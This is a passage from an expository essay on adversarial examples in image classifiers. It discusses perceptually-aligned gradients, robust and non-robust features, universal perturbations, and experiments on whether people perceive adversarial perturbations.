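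The argument about filling in gaps applies to L2 training but not to L-infinity training, because L-infinity training penalises, to first order, the sum of the absolute entries, which is 0.8 in both cases. The argument about noise applies to both kinds of training, since unnecessary entries increase either norm.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* gives a more general explanation, off-manifold robustness. The data manifold is the set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel values. A model is robust off the manifold if its output changes little when a perturbation leads away from this set. Its gradient then has only small components in those directions, so it mostly follows the ways in which real images differ. Networks trained with noise, randomised smoothing or a penalty on the gradient's length all had this property.

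This explanation doesn't require the network to give up any useful features. A useful feature must vary between real images, so a direction in which real images never vary can't help to classify them. Removing the gradient's components in such directions would make the gradient look cleaner without reducing accuracy.

Results for weak adversarial training support the same conclusion. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* found aligned gradients in networks trained with a small perturbation budget, whose test accuracy was comparable to that of standard networks. If the noise had consisted mainly of features that the networks needed, removing it should have lowered their accuracy. The result isn't decisive, because the networks might have replaced those features with others that predict the same labels.

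Smoothing can't be the whole effect of stronger adversarial training, however. Such training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the network loses something useful. The relabelling control of Ilyas and colleagues also suggests this, because a new network trained on fixed-target perturbations from a robust model learned almost nothing about the true classes. Smoothing methods can also remove non-robust features. For example, the earlier corner pixel differed by only 6 steps between dogs and cats, so training with random noise of 30 steps would make it nearly useless to the network.

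In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. This made the classifiers more robust, and better alignment gave more robustness. But both explanations predict this result, since a cleaner gradient could mean less noise or less reliance on fragile features.

A version of the relabelling experiment could test whether adversarial training removes only noise or removes non-robust features. Researchers could split a standard model's perturbations into the part that lies along a robust model's gradient and the remainder, then train new networks on each part with fixed targets. A network trained on the remainder should learn to recognise the true classes of ordinary images if adversarial training removes non-robust features, and should learn nothing about those images if it removes only noise. The test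 would need several robust models, because one model might miss a robust feature, which would then end up in the remainder.

### Recognisable patterns from standard models

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". In 2020, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, challenged this view with recognisable patterns from standard networks. They argued that a perturbation made for one image mainly reflects the peculiarities of that image. They therefore computed a single perturbation that would push many images towards the same target class:

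1. Choose a target class, a starting image called the seed, and 256 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set.
2. Compute gradients for the seed and a batch of these photographs, give the seed as much weight as all the others together, and update the shared perturbation.
3. Scale the perturbation back whenever its L2 length exceeds 10.
4. Repeat until the network gives the target class an average probability of at least 0.8.
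5. Pass the perturbation itself through the network's convolutional layers, multiply the regions that cause strong activity by 5, and set the rest to zero.
6. Continue for 300 more steps, repeating the fifth step every 50.

The perturbations showed patterns that a person could connect with the target class, such as nails or a centipede. These patterns appeared with VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, even when the set contained no photograph of the target class. Jalwana and colleagues concluded that perturbations are primitive features of the target class, and that this "drastically weakens" the case for a mismatch between networks and human perception. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) repeats the argument at greater length but omits the word "drastically".

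The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Jalwana and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and did not measure how often people recognised them. The fifth step also deliberately clears much of the background, so the finished pictures can't show where an unrestricted attack would make its changes, although some patterns appeared before that step. The budget is also fairly large. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 10 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image allows each value to change by about 6.6 of 255 steps.

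Optimising over many images also favours patterns that work whatever the picture contains, such as a large, clear shape. A standard network uses both robust and non-robust features, so an attack that must work on many images may find the robust ones. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* supports this possibility, since new networks learned less from perturbations that worked on many images than from those made for a single image.

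For each image, Menn and colleagues averaged the perturbations from 270 networks and tested whether people could recognise the outlines that remained. They used 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes. For display, they reversed the sign of each averaged perturbation and adjusted its brightness and contrast. Twelve people then chose a label from the 20 classes. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest score in each of four groups of pictures, and the remaining scores averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, identified 56% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

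People recognised the original object in the perturbations, not the wrong class. The attacks were untargeted, and Menn and colleagues found that such attacks tend to subtract the object's own features from the image, which they call "masking". The experiment is good evidence that perturbations contain a faint negative of the object, but it doesn't show that people can see features of the class the network predicts.

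In targeted attacks, recognisable features of the target class appeared when the two classes were similar. A perturbation that turned a Siamese cat into a tiger made its fur orange, strengthened its stripes and changed its eyes from blue to orange. Menn and colleagues found it hard to get similar results for very different classes, such as cat and car. They suggest that each network adds different car features, which cancel out when averaged.

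They also argue that the recognisable part is what fools the networks. To compare attacks of equal size, they kept only the sign of each value in the averaged perturbations and set its size to 0.02, or about 5 on a 255-step scale. These perturbations reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations computed on only one of the networks left the other three with an average accuracy of 63.3%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

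This test doesn't isolate the recognisable part. Taking the sign of each value makes every faint background change as large as the changes on the object, so the perturbation covers the whole image again. Averaging over 270 networks also preserves any non-robust features they share. In a more direct test, Menn and colleagues set all the weaker values to zero, and the remaining perturbation still made ResNet-50 classify a wallet as a mailbag. Measuring the success rates of the strong and weak parts separately on many images would show how much each contributes.

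### Experiments with brief exposures

If perturbations contain patterns that people can also detect, those patterns should influence which labels people choose. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate the labels that machines gave to fooling images, including ones that looked like television static and collages of features. In 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Many of the images also looked nothing like photographs with small perturbations.

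In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested perturbed photographs on 38 people. They showed each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked people to choose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32 or 40 out of 255, four or five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They computed the perturbations against ten ImageNet networks together, after adding a layer that blurred the image away from the centre, as the eye does. People can't see fine noise at the edge of their visual field, so putting it there wouldn't help to fool them.

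As a control, the experimenters turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The inverted perturbation had the same size and texture but no longer matched the image, and it changed the test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but marginal for spiders and snakes. In another condition, people had to choose between two classes when the photograph belonged to neither. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance in all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than make images harder to see.

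Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect in an experiment on 38 participants, with the same class pairs and kind of control as the earlier experiment. With a budget of 32 steps, the correctly placed perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The two experiments are so similar that we should not count them as independent evidence.

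Perturbations this large may also add visible features. Elsayed and colleagues noticed altered textures and disrupted or strengthened edges, and one cat looked like a dog even after long viewing, though people with enough time usually identified the original object. The results show that people and networks can share some sensitivities, but not that people respond to the fainter patterns in ordinary attacks.

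### Experiments without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side until they chose the one that looked more like a given class. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its original content couldn't favour either answer. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants and compared a different pair of perturbations.

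| Pair of images | Choices above the 50% expected by chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One made more like its own class, one made less like it | 3 to 5 points |
| One pushed towards the target class, one with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Two pushed towards different target classes | 5 to 7 points |

The last design rules out more alternative explanations than the others. Participants answered two questions about the same pair of images, such as which image of an omelette looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck, and their answers changed with the question. A general preference for sharper or less distorted images can't explain this. In the other designs, sharpness or distortion could have affected people's choices, although Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that distortion did.

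The effect was small but present even at 2 steps, where people's choices in the last design followed the perturbation 52% of the time. For a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations, the figure was 85.3%. If we assume that choices were random whenever the perturbation had no influence, it influenced people on 4% of trials and the network on 71%. People made few errors when classifying a single perturbed image, even at 16 steps.

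The source of the perturbation mattered more when participants compared two kinds directly. At 16 steps, they chose perturbations from a self-attention network (a type that includes vision transformers) over those from a convolutional network 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and participants tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. This fits the idea that people respond mainly to changes that follow the structure of the picture.

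### Non-robust features that people can recognise

These results count against the word "incomprehensible" more than against the feature account, because the formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't involve a human observer. Faint whiskers could meet that definition even though a person would recognise them if they were amplified.

The human experiments also don't show that people understand what the network detects. A person who chooses correctly 52% of the time may respond to a pattern without being able to see or name it. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared response to subtle statistics of natural images, an explanation compatible with perturbations containing useful features.

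The feature account would be weaker if the recognisable part of a perturbation caused its whole effect. Menn and colleagues come close to claiming this, and suggest that networks learn from relabelled images because the perturbations contain recognisable characteristics. But if those characteristics were robust features, the visible content of the fixed-target dataset should have outweighed them, as Goh's test with robust linear features indicated. Non-robust features, in the form of small, fragile parts of recognisable patterns, would better explain why the networks learn from these images.

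The way researchers made the perturbations also limits what we can infer about ordinary attacks. Elsayed, Veerabadran and Menn all combined several networks, which favours patterns that the networks share and suppresses adversarial bugs. Showing people perturbations made from a single network, grouped by how well they transfer to other networks, could test whether people respond only to the shared patterns.
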